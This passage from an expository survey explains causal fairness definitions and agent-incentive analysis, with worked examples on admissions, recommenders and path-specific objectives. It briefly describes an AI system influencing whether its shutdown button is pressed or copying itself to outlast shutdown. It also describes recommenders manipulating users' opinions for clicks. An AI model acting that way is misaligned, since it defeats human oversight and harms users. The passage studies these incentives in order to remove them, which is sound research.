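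Their own example raises doubts about this. A model predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. In the graph, race affects address, and address affects how many accidents get recorded but not how many occur. Age affects accidents, and marital status affects nothing. Race has a response incentive but no value of information, age has value of information but no response incentive, and marital status has neither. The design therefore passes the combined criterion, even though the model would rate drivers of one race as riskier because of how accidents are recorded in their neighbourhoods.

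Value of information is more useful for identifying a risk in the university's redesign. Race is useful to a model that doesn't have high school as an input, so any variable that reveals race would be useful too. If the university later added applicants' postcodes, and race affects where people live, the response incentive would return.

### What the fairness theorem guarantees

*Agent Incentives* proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a protected variable A if and only if A has a response incentive.

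One direction follows almost immediately. If there is no response incentive, then under some optimal policy, changing the value we set A to never changes the decision, whatever the background values are. Such a policy is counterfactually fair.

The proof of the other direction must account for random choices, because the lender who swaps heads and tails between groups is counterfactually fair but still responds to group. Suppose some optimal policy is counterfactually fair and makes random choices. Randomising between two decisions can be optimal only if both are equally good. Counterfactual fairness means that the policy chooses among the same decisions for the actual person and their counterfactual version. We can therefore list the possible decisions in a fixed order and always take the first one the policy might have chosen. This new policy is also optimal and never responds to A, so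 A has no response incentive.

The absence of a response incentive guarantees less than it may seem to:

- Only some optimal policy has to be fair. Suppose a model must predict "pass" or "fail" for an applicant whose chances are exactly even. It could predict a pass for men and a fail for women without losing any expected accuracy, so an optimal model could be unfair even if gender has no response incentive.
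- Training may not find an optimal policy. With little data, the university's model could pick up a chance association between gender and grades and use it.

The converse also fails for trained models. A model that predicted 65 for everyone, whatever its inputs, would be counterfactually fair even if those inputs included high school and there were a response incentive on race.

Another limitation of the graphical test is that a path in the graph shows only that a response incentive is possible. In the insurance example, an insurer who sees only engine power has a response incentive on gender. If the insurer also sees gender, the best prediction subtracts gender's effect on engine power, so it no longer responds to gender. The test still allows a response incentive because the graph has paths from gender to the prediction and both observations are useful, and the test doesn't use the equations.

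### Fair labels, unfair predictions

A response incentive, like a violation of noninterference, is either present or absent. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) instead compare the sizes of differences between groups. They ask when a model's predictions differ more between groups than its labels, the actual outcomes in its training data.

In the first example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test. Its only input is whether their degree is in maths or statistics. Among the applicants, 80% of men and 20% of women studied maths. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass.

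Suppose the model minimises squared error. Its best prediction is the probability of passing, which is 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the average gap between men and women is the same 1.2 percentage points. If the model must instead predict "pass" or "fail" and loses a point for each mistake, it does best by predicting that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails. It then predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points, although the data and the graph are unchanged. Sex has a response incentive in both versions, so knowing that a response incentive exists doesn't tell us whether the effect is small or large.

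Squared error doesn't always prevent this. In another example, a model predicts the result of a final music test from an initial test that is biased against women. Equally many men and women have high aptitude, and 95% of people with high aptitude pass the final test, as do 5% of the rest. Every man with high aptitude passes the initial test, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do, and 5% of people with low aptitude pass it. Men and women pass the final test equally often, so the labels are fair. Yet the best predictions are about 0.04 lower for women on average, because the model can't treat a woman's failure on the initial test as weaker evidence of low aptitude than a man's.

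Showing the model each person's sex closes the gap. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this always works when the best prediction is the expected outcome, as it is with squared error. Their proof extends the insurance result to equations that aren't linear, and gives another reason to distrust unawareness. But showing the model sex doesn't help every woman. The prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the initial test, and falls from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed. The guarantee can disappear if an employer uses a cut-off to turn the predictions into decisions, since this brings back the all-or-nothing predictions of the first example. Accepting each person with a probability equal to their prediction would preserve the guarantee.

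The same paper finds a problem with judging causal paths one at a time. Suppose résumé reviewers give maths and statistics degrees 5 points each, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model learns to predict these scores from the degree alone. Since 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, it predicts 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. The path from sex through degree to score therefore carries the reviewers' prejudice against women, even though people may regard that path as fair because degrees are relevant to the job.

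Ashurst and colleagues warn that methods for removing effects along unfair paths, including Nabi and Shpitser's training constraint and Chiappa's correction of individual predictions, risk moving those effects onto approved paths. They suggest comparing the effect along each approved path in the predictions with the effect along the same path in the labels. Here the effect is 0.72 points in the predictions and zero in the labels, which are the reviewers' scores.

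Their graphical conditions for an incentive to widen the gap are easy to meet. For arbitrary loss functions, some useful feature only has to be statistically related to the protected variable. To see how often a wider gap results, they generated random six-variable models that met the conditions. The gap in predictions exceeded the gap in labels by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models where the loss depended only on whether the prediction was right, and in 16% of those where the best prediction was the expected outcome. Random models may not resemble real data, but the result suggests that the conditions are more useful for ruling out a wider gap than for predicting one.

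### When a response is wanted

An incentive to respond to a variable is a problem when the variable is race, but *Agent Incentives* points out that it is desirable when the variable is a shutdown button, because a system whose best policy ignores the button is unsafe.

A response incentive is a weak requirement for this purpose, because the decision only has to change for some value of the variable in some circumstances. A machine that sped up when told to stop would satisfy it. Carey's thesis describes other ways a shutdown button can fail. A system might influence whether anyone presses the button (an instrumental control incentive, where the system gains through its effect on a variable), or it might copy itself and keep having effects after it stops. Carey proves that a system will not harm its human overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

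### Several decisions and unknown graphs

The 2021 results cover one decision, optimal policies and a known graph. Later work has relaxed some of these limits. Carey describes a complete graphical test of which observations are useful when there are several decisions, provided that each later decision-maker still has whatever earlier information matters. As of 2024, nobody had a complete test for the remaining cases. The hiring arrangement in which one language model summarises résumés and another decides from the summaries is probably one of these, because the best way to write the summaries and the best way to read them depend on each other.

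Assuming that the graph is known is demanding for systems that work on many different tasks. *Agent Incentives* requires an analyst to draw the graph. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), the language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its own task, acts on it and revises it as it learns more. This makes the agent's reasoning easier to inspect, but if the agent leaves out the arrow from race to high school, its diagram will show no incentive to respond to race.

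The system may also act on a different model of the world from the analyst's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that an AI system's behaviour follows some structural causal model, and derives bounds on what an observer can infer about the system's decisions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) builds an incentive into a running agent and measures whether the agent's behaviour changes. It classes the 2021 analysis as descriptive, because that analysis takes a causal graph as given and derives the incentives from it.

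## Limiting an agent's influence on a person

So far, we have discussed limiting the influence of something about a person, such as their race, on a decision. People may also want to limit a system's influence on a person. For example, a system that recommends posts chooses what its users read, but the users may not want it to shape their opinions.

Full noninterference would be too strict here. With the system's choice of posts as the secret input and the user's opinion as the visible output, the opinion would have to stay the same whatever the user read. Most proposals address the narrower problem of a system that changes people's opinions because it gains by doing so.

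### Influence that an agent can use

The second main example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender that decides which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect clicks indirectly, because reading posts can change a user's opinions. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system might get more clicks by first showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

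Carey and colleagues gave an early definition of this kind of incentive, now called an instrumental control incentive. Let D be the agent's decision under an optimal policy, U its utility, and X(d) the value that X would have had under a different decision d. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy, the agent can face some situation in which

E[U(D, X(d))] ≠ E[U(D)] for some alternative decision d,

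where E is the expected value given what the agent sees. On the left, the agent's actual decision affects everything except X, which takes the value it would have had under d. If the two sides differ, the agent's utility depends on its influence on X. The difference is the natural indirect effect of the decision on the utility through X.

In this example, the system can show balanced or polarising posts to a user with moderate opinions. Balanced posts leave the user moderate and polarising posts make the user extreme. The table gives invented figures for the expected clicks in every combination, including those that never occur.

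| Posts shown | Clicks from a moderate user | Clicks from an extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30 | 10 |
| Polarising | 20 | 45 |

Balanced posts lead to 30 clicks and polarising posts to 45, so the optimal policy is to show polarising posts. If the user saw the polarising posts but kept the opinions they would have had after seeing balanced ones, there would be only 20 clicks. The system therefore gains 25 clicks by influencing the user's opinions. A moderate user likes the polarising posts less than the balanced ones (20 clicks against 30), so the system shows them only because they change the user's opinions.

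A causal influence diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X. If the decision can't affect X, then X(d) is the same as X. If X can't affect the utility, replacing X with X(d) doesn't change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive.

An agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on X only if it can influence X and would gain from doing so. Carey and colleagues contrast this with an older test, which required only that the agent would benefit from setting X. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it cannot make that happen, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the resignation. Likewise, the recommender has no such incentive on the opinions that users held before it showed them anything.

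### Rewarding predicted clicks

Designers can remove the incentive by changing the reward. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks, where the predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but these opinions no longer affect the reward, which removes the path from decision to opinions to utility. In the invented example, the model predicts 30 clicks for balanced posts and 20 for polarising ones, so the system shows balanced posts. It still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it keeps looking for posts the user will like.

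The prediction has to be about the original user. If the company trained its model on the histories of people who had already read many polarising posts, the model might predict the clicks of users whose opinions had changed. The system would then be rewarded as if it had changed those opinions itself. *Agent Incentives* suggests avoiding this by predicting how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one the user saw.

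### Path-specific objectives

The same idea works for other variables. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe how to train an agent as if its actions couldn't affect certain variables, which they call "delicate". A delicate variable has two properties:

- It is hard to specify a good reward for it. For example, there may be no acceptable ranking of political views, or the law may forbid an agent to aim for a particular market price.
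- Deliberate action can easily cause harm through it.

Designers would usually try to write a better reward. For a recommender, that would mean deciding which opinions users ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the agent no incentive to influence opinions.

Their training procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the variables that describe the world into delicate and ordinary ones.
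2. Choose a default course of action, and work out what values the delicate variables would have under it.
3. Score each possible action in a simulation, where the ordinary variables respond to the action but the delicate variables take their default values.
4. Train the agent to choose the actions with the highest scores.

Ordinary training scores an action a by U(a, Z(a)), where Z stands for the delicate variables, and this procedure scores it by U(a, Z(default)). The new score equals the action's natural direct effect plus a constant, so the agent gets no credit for any indirect effect through Z.

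Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default values. The most principled is to simulate a trustworthy policy and see how the delicate variables change under it. If that is impossible, designers can use a rule for how the variables normally change, or freeze them at their current values. With all three methods, the default values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the delicate variables.

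Several earlier proposals are versions of this method. The redesigned recommender takes the third option by freezing a model of the user's preferences. Other researchers had proposed judging future states by the agent's current reward function, so that the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. That also freezes a delicate variable, the reward function.

### An ice cream and a person in the way

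Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a very small environment, where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always works but earns a reward of only 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward itself. The person's position is the delicate variable.

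The designers also calculated each agent's return with a penalty of 11 for pushing. Training did not include this penalty, which represents what the designers wanted but could not write down.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average return | Average return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short way | 10 | -1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
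| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way unless the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the path-specific agent's simulation, the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing the person therefore never clears the way, so the long route has the highest score.

The third agent sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then takes the short way, because its training stops it from expecting to change the person's position but still lets it notice that the position has changed. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, since the path is already clear and taking the long way would help nobody. But the agent also has no reason to help the person out of the river. And if the push itself earned a small reward, the path-specific agent would push the person, because its score doesn't include what happens to them.

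### Changing tastes in a simulated recommender

The second experiment used a simulated recommender from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Twenty copies of the environment ran in parallel for 2,000 steps. At each step, a neural network received a sample of users and chose an article type for each. Users who clicked became more loyal and so appeared more often, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst.

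That selection rewards networks whose users have become easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and loyalty as ordinary, because they thought a company may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change people's tastes. They then calculated the selection scores as if preferences had followed a default course. They ran the experiment with 100 random seeds.

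All three ways of setting the default reduced the change in preferences by similar amounts, though simulating a default policy (here, random recommendations) did slightly better than the other two. The systems remained about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had instead proposed moving the networks between environments at every step. This slowed learning at first, so preferences changed less, but the networks eventually became more accurate and changed preferences more.

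Preferences still changed under every method, even when recommendations were random, because users in the simulation always come to like what they see. A more accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it changes their tastes faster even when nothing rewards it for doing so. The experiment supports the claim that the method weakens a bad incentive, but it also shows that removing the incentive doesn't make a system safe.

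### Effects the agent has no use for

In the invented example, suppose moderate users click on polarising posts 35 times instead of 20. The redesigned system then predicts 35 clicks for polarising posts and 30 for balanced ones, so it shows the polarising posts. The system has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, since it would make the same choice if posts had no effect on those opinions, but the user still becomes extreme.

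Even when there is no instrumental control incentive on a user's opinions, every optimal policy may still change them. Response incentives differ in this respect, because when a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy does not respond to it.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore need a third condition, which they call stability: actions that don't aim at the delicate variable are unlikely to harm it. They compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making someone type a folder's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password helps with both. Their method suits variables that are safe in this sense but not secure. They hypothesize, without proof, that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear competing messages and can think critically. They say that a single example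 can prove a system unstable, but that showing it is stable is an empirical matter of degree. They also credit Armstrong and Gorman with observing that an agent may systematically influence a delicate variable it has no incentive to control, if that variable is statistically related to the agent's utility.

In a 2025 version of their work, Carey and colleagues add an impact incentive, which also covers side effects. It exists when every optimal policy changes a variable from the value it would have had under some baseline policy. The graph allows an impact incentive whenever the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even along separate paths. In the redesigned recommender, the choice of posts still affects both opinions and predicted clicks, so the graph allows an impact incentive on opinions.

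Designers could instead subtract a penalty whenever a user's opinions move away from the baseline. But the penalty is part of the agent's utility, so it creates a new path from the decision through opinions to utility. This gives the agent an instrumental control incentive to keep opinions near the baseline, whereas a path-specific objective would let them drift. For example, if the baseline is what the user believed on the first day and a conversation with a friend starts to change the user's mind, the system gains by working against that change.

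### Boundaries around a person

Some writers on AI safety start from the person instead of the agent's incentives. In a series of posts in 2022, Andrew Critch proposed that people, cells and countries have boundaries, such as skin, membranes and borders, that others should respect. The post *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* condenses Critch's mathematical definition. It begins with a person and an environment, each with a state that influences its own next state, and then places a boundary between them.

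A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of the world from another. Once we know the blanket's state, learning about one side gives us no further information about the other. Suppose a guard in a sealed room communicates with the outside only by notes passed through a slot. If we know every note, finding out what the guard is thinking doesn't improve our predictions about what happens outside.

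Critch divides the boundary into perceptions, which the environment mostly controls, and actions, which the person mostly controls. This makes the blanket "directed", since influence enters through perceptions and leaves through actions. Two quantities measure how far the real world departs from this picture:

- **Infiltration** is the conditional mutual information between the environment now and the person's inner state and actions at the next moment, given their inner state, actions and perceptions now.
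- **Exfiltration** is the conditional mutual information between the person's inner state now and the environment and perceptions at the next moment, given the actions, perceptions and environment now.

Conditional mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another when we already know a third. Critch combines its values over time, for example by averaging them. An implant that changed someone's thoughts directly would cause infiltration, and a scanner that read their thoughts would cause exfiltration.

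Something can cross a boundary without violating it. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary if each one's own way of making decisions still operates and leads it to open up. Critch represents this way of making decisions as a rule that gives the next inner state and action from the current inner state, action and perceptions. A system respects a person's boundary when such a rule continues to describe the person accurately.

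Polarising posts are a difficult case for this definition. They reach the user through the screen, as an honest argument would, so they pass through perceptions and cause no infiltration. Whenever infiltration is zero, some rule describes the person's next step exactly, including how they react to manipulation. The definition can therefore rule out manipulation only if we limit which rules count as the person's own way of deciding, and Critch leaves that choice open. Rushby's policies, which restrict only routes, had the same limitation.

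### When the record shows no leak

Mutual information depends on what actually varies. Suppose an agent controls an implant that sets a person's opinion to 0 or 1, and the agent always sends 1. The infiltration is 0 bits, because a signal that never varies can't reduce anyone's uncertainty. But if we intervened to make the agent send 0, the person's opinion would change. If we chose the signal by tossing a fair coin, the infiltration would be 1 bit.

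The two approaches agree if the variables describe the whole state of the world and every state of the environment can occur with every state of the person and their boundary. Infiltration is then zero exactly when changing the environment never changes the probabilities of the person's next state and action. This is probabilistic noninterference over a single step, with the environment as the secret input. If some combinations of states cannot occur, zero infiltration is weaker evidence of noninterference. Tschantz and colleagues ran into the same problem with records of Google's advertisements.

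Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found a similar disagreement in a less contrived system. They studied a row of cells, each either on or off, whose next states depend on their own current states and those of their two neighbours. They compared two measures of one neighbour's influence:

- Transfer entropy, a conditional mutual information, is how much the neighbour's state improves a prediction of the cell's next state from the cell's own past (here, its last 16 states).
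- Information flow is how much the cell's next state depends on the neighbour's when an experimenter sets the neighbour's state by intervention.

Most of the pattern is a background that repeats every few steps. A cell there is almost perfectly predictable from its own past, so the transfer entropy is close to zero. But the cells can produce such a long cycle only by affecting each other, and changing a neighbour would change the cell. Averaged over the whole pattern, transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the other neighbour. Information flow was 0.523 bits.

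Critch's measure uses only the present state, not 16 past ones, so the figures don't carry over directly, but it has the same weakness. A recommender that had treated everyone alike for years could strongly affect opinions and leave little statistical trace. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend establishing what causes what, where possible, before measuring how much information passes.

Incomplete records can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a news story changes both the posts that a system shows and the opinions of a user who never sees those posts. If the record leaves out the story, the posts will help predict the user's opinions without affecting them.

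### Indirect routes, consent and baselines

A rule about an agent's interface, such as "don't send this person political messages", covers only one route of influence. The agent could instead persuade the person's brother, who then persuades the person. If the causal model includes the brother, the test for an instrumental control incentive also covers the path from the agent's decision through the brother to the person's opinion. Tschantz and colleagues had to treat Google and its advertisers as one system for a similar reason.

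With a model of the world, we can also approve some causal paths and forbid others. We might accept a change of opinion that results from evidence the person has examined, but not one that results from fear or exhaustion. These are path-specific judgments, like those about the applicant's experience. They distinguish honest argument from manipulation even though both reach the person through the screen, but they are difficult to apply when a single message does both.

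Consent is another natural candidate for an approved intermediary, but the agent may gain by pressing the person until they agree. If the agent can increase its utility through an action that requires the person's consent, there is a path from its decision through consent to its utility, so the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on consent. Designers could treat consent as a delicate variable and score the agent using the answer the person would have given to a neutral request. That would remove the reward for pressure, but someone would have to define a neutral request.

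These definitions require agreement about which variables to include. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide reality into variables, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question. But Critch conjectures that groups can agree on boundaries more easily than on other preferences, because mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everyone. The formulas may mean the same thing to everyone, but no one can apply them until someone decides what counts as the inside of a person and what counts as their boundary.

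People also have to agree on a baseline. Suppose a user's opinion on some question is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 after a year on a platform. It would have been 4 if they had read nothing, 5 if the platform had shown them random posts, and 6 if they had spent the year on a rival platform. The platform's influence on this user is therefore 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the baseline.

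## Does the causal definition differ from equal rates, and what does it cost?

An employer can check demographic parity with only a record of who got which decision. Checking counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model, which is the hardest part to get right. If the two definitions always agreed, the employer could compare rates and wouldn't need the model.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two definitions nearly agree. They support this with a theorem in each direction and a comparison of algorithms on the law school data.

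### Two theorems and two simple benchmarks

Both theorems assume that the background variables are statistically independent of the protected variable. Rosenblatt and Witter defend this on the ground that a person's inherent "worthiness" would otherwise depend on race or sex. Given this assumption, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity:

1. Take everyone in group 0. If the rule is counterfactually fair, moving them all to group 1 would leave the distribution of their decisions unchanged.
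2. Background variables have the same distribution in both groups, so group 0 after the move is statistically identical to the actual group 1.
3. The actual decisions in the two groups therefore have the same distribution.

The proof of the converse starts with any rule that satisfies demographic parity and treats its output as the background variable. If the rule gives an applicant 26, the applicant's background variable is 26, and a new predictor outputs that value. Parity makes this variable independent of group, as the assumption requires. Nothing in the model affects a background variable, so changing the applicant's group leaves the prediction at 26.

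They then compared the three methods from the 2017 paper with two benchmarks that use no causal model. Each benchmark takes an ordinary prediction, finds the student's rank among people of the same race and sex, and assigns the value at that rank in the whole population. Only one benchmark assumes bell-shaped distributions. In the table, a p-value near zero means predictions clearly differ between the four groups defined by race and sex.

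| Method | Typical error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.881 | near 0 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | near 0 |
| Benchmark, bell-shaped | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Benchmark, any shape | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | near 0 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.95 |

The benchmarks beat Level 2 on accuracy, and Level 2 was the only 2017 method whose predictions passed the test for equal groups. However, Rosenblatt and Witter's version of Level 1 was only unawareness, because they thought variables unaffected by race and sex were too rare to rely on. They also relied on their theorem instead of testing whether the benchmarks are counterfactually fair under a causal model of law school.

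The benchmarks would work well in the hiring example, where members of group 1 score 12 points lower on average under M + 2L. If the background values have the same distribution in both groups, subtracting each group's average from its members' scores ranks applicants exactly as the counterfactually fair formula M + 2L + 12A does.

### Equal rates, opposite decisions

Silva replied that the converse theorem relies on mistaking a mathematical construction for a real cause. In an invented example of the problem, two groups attend different schools, half of each group passes an exam, and a college admits everyone who passes. Both groups have a 50% admission rate.

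In one possible world, half of all people are able, and able people pass whichever school they attend, so changing an applicant's group would not change whether they pass. In another, half of all people learn best from lectures and half from practical work. Group 0's schools only lecture, group 1's schools only set practical work, and people pass if the teaching suits them.

| Learns best from | Result in group 0 | Result in group 1 |
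|---|---|---|
| Lectures | Pass | Fail |
| Practical work | Fail | Pass |

Here every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group, yet the college's rule still has perfect demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would treat the exam result as a hidden trait that group membership doesn't affect, which is true in the first world and false in the second.

Nobody can use the pass rates to distinguish these worlds. Even an experiment that randomly assigned children to the two groups would find half of each group passing. To tell the worlds apart, someone would have to measure how people learn.

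Silva uses continuous test scores instead. Each person has a score in group 0 and a score in group 1, but we only observe one of them, so we can't observe how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose scores in both groups are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the college admits everyone above 0. An applicant with a score of 1 gets in. As a member of the other group, their chance of rejection would have been 0% if the correlation is 1, 28% if it is 0.5, and 50% if it is 0. The college admits half of each group in all three cases.

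Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a rule with parity can be counterfactually unfair under a given causal model. Their theorem covers the case where an analyst has only the rule and may choose the model. It is correct for that case, but it shows only that the rule would be fair under some model, while a rejected applicant wants to know whether it is fair in the actual world. Despite this limit, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the theorem as showing that the two definitions are equivalent.

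The theorem that counterfactual fairness implies parity is better supported. Silva accepts it for simple causal graphs, but it depends on the independence assumption. The earlier formula that uses the mother's race when only the applicant's own race is protected is counterfactually fair, yet its rates could differ enormously between groups. Selection can also violate the assumption. The law school data include only admitted students, and if schools demanded more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black students in the data would have more knowledge on average.

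Where the assumption holds, comparing rates can refute counterfactual fairness but can't confirm it. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates in the Berkeley graph when there are no hidden common causes. Under that condition, we can rule out counterfactual fairness from Berkeley's unequal admission rates without estimating a counterfactual.

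The dispute also doesn't affect path-specific fairness. In the hiring example, the formula M + 2L + 8A satisfies the path-specific definition even though its scores are 4 points lower on average in group 1, because that definition allows the effect of applicants' own choices. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes a range of definitions between demographic parity and predictive parity, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Which definition applies depends on which causal paths people accept as business necessity.

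### How far apart they are in practice

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* gives the most useful account of the relationship. Its model includes a hidden ability that is independent of group and can be recovered from the data. Counterfactual fairness requires both groups to have the same distribution of predictions at each level of ability. In the invented example, the college admits all the lecture learners in group 0 and none in group 1, and does the reverse for practical learners, so the groups' overall admission rates match but their rates within each type of learner do not.

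*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more realistic version, in which a university could equalise its admission rates for men and women by admitting only the women who had faced fewer barriers.

On the law school data, the difference between the definitions depended on how the researchers inferred ability. They measured the gap in predictions between Black and white students of equal ability. When they inferred ability from a structural model like the 2017 one, a method that only enforced overall parity removed 91% of this gap. A method that enforced parity within ability levels removed 99%, with almost the same error. This partly supports the word "basically". But when a neural network inferred ability, the method that only enforced overall parity left a gap more than 16 times as large as the original one. Depending on which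 estimate of ability they trusted, an analyst would think either that the causal definition adds little to overall parity or that enforcing overall parity is harmful.

### Two graphs that produce the same data

Demographic parity is one of many criteria that we can compute from data on group, inputs, outcome and decision. Others compare groups' error rates, or the outcomes of people in different groups with the same prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no such criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination, which means that the protected variable affects the predictor through a path with no approved variable on it.

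The proof uses two causal graphs adapted from Hardt, Price and Srebro. A is the group, coded as 1 or -1 with equal probability; Y is the outcome to predict, also 1 or -1; and X1 and X2 are features. The noise terms are standard normal, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) turns any number into a probability.

| | Graph 1: A → X1 → Y, with A and X1 → X2 | Graph 2: A → Y → X2, with A and X2 → X1 |
|---|---|---|
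| X1 | A + 1 + noise with probability s(2A), otherwise A - 1 + noise | A + X2 |
| Y | 1 with probability s(2 × X1) | 1 with probability s(2A) |
| X2 | X1 - A | Y + noise |
| Best score | X1 | A + X2 |

Suppose people have approved X1. In Graph 1, group affects the outcome only through X1, and the best score is X1 itself, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In Graph 2, group affects the outcome without going through X1. The best score combines A and X2, so group affects it through two unapproved paths.

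The two graphs produce identical data. In both, X1 is centred on 2 for 88% of people with A = 1 and on 0 for the other 12%. Someone with a given X1 has a probability s(2 × X1) of a good outcome, X2 equals X1 - A, and the best score equals X1. Any criterion computed from these data must give the same result for both graphs, although only one of the two predictors has unresolved discrimination.

How much this matters depends on two features of the proof. First, the scores in Graph 2 always equal X1, so a programmer could get the same scores by reading X1 directly, which is an approved path. Second, the numbers in the graphs must balance exactly. In Graph 2, for example, A and Y are unrelated among people with the same X1, although nothing in the arrows implies it. Analysts often assume such coincidences don't occur, which lets them use data to rule out some graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues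 reply that exact cancellation is normal when someone has designed a predictor to achieve it. M + 2L + 12A is one such predictor.

Unlike the two worlds of the exam, these graphs are easy to tell apart by experiment. If we could set X1 ourselves, the outcome would change in Graph 1 but not in Graph 2. Some causal questions therefore need an experiment to answer, and counterfactual fairness can need more than an experiment.

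### A lottery for college places

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) studied what an institution with the right causal model would give up to satisfy the definition. They simulated 100,000 college applicants, a third of them from a target group with fewer educational opportunities. G is 1 for the target group and 0 for everyone else. Each noise term is a separate standard normal draw.

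- Opportunity: E = 1 - G + noise
- Preparation: M = E + noise
- Test score: T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M + 7 × noise
- Probability of graduating if admitted: s(M)

The college has places for half the applicants and sees only their group and test score. It values graduates and puts extra value on each student from the target group. Decision-makers may set this extra value differently.

For several causal definitions of fairness, the researchers computed the best policy that satisfies the definition. Each of these policies was Pareto dominated, meaning that some other policy produced more graduates and also admitted more students from the target group. For counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that admitted every applicant with probability one half, whatever their score.

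A lottery that admits half of each group is dominated. If the college instead admitted the top half of each group by test score, it would have the same number of target-group students and more graduates. It could then give a few borderline places to the target group and have more of both than the lottery.

It is less obvious why fairness should require a lottery at all. Imagine only two scores, high and low, and suppose that anyone's score might have been either one had they been in the other group. Say a high scorer in group 0 would have had a 60% chance of a high score in group 1. Counterfactual fairness then requires that

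admission chance (group 0, high) = 0.6 × chance (group 1, high) + 0.4 × chance (group 1, low).

We can suppose the largest of the four admission chances belongs to high scorers in group 0. It is an average of the two chances in group 1, and neither of those can be larger, so both must equal it. The chance for low scorers in group 0 is also an average of those two, so all four chances are equal. If the college also knew each applicant's age, which race doesn't affect, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

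The argument holds only if the effect of group on the score varies unpredictably between people with the same score. In the simulation, this variation comes from the E × M term. An applicant outside the target group with opportunity E and preparation M would have scored 7 + E + M points lower in that group. The loss is 9 points for an average applicant and 11 for one with E = M = 2, and the college can't see E or M. If we delete the E × M term, everyone loses 8 points. The college can then use a cut-off 8 points lower for the target group, which is counterfactually fair and admits the top half of each group. No policy could then produce more graduates without admitting fewer students from the target group.

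Nilforoshan and colleagues mention the exception for constant shifts but expect it to be rare, since race probably affects test scores in complicated ways. The hiring example falls under the exception, as does any model with linear equations, added noise and no products of variables. Because these simple models avoid the lottery result, they are a poor guide to realistic ones, where it is more likely to apply.

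### Who would prefer another policy

The general theorem extends beyond this simulation and also covers path-specific fairness. An undominated policy must admit the strongest applicants within each group, because replacing a weaker admitted applicant with a stronger rejected one from the same group advances everyone's goals. This amounts to one cut-off per group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, the college can choose only one cut-off freely, but the fairness definitions usually impose several conditions. These could all hold only by a coincidence that a small change in the applicants would destroy. The theorem therefore covers "almost every" population, meaning that a population drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception.

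Its main assumptions are:

- The decision-makers agree on who is worth admitting and on the order of applicants within each group. They differ only in how much they value diversity.
- The values of each applicant's actual and counterfactual versions vary continuously and are not locked together. This excludes the constant 8-point shift.

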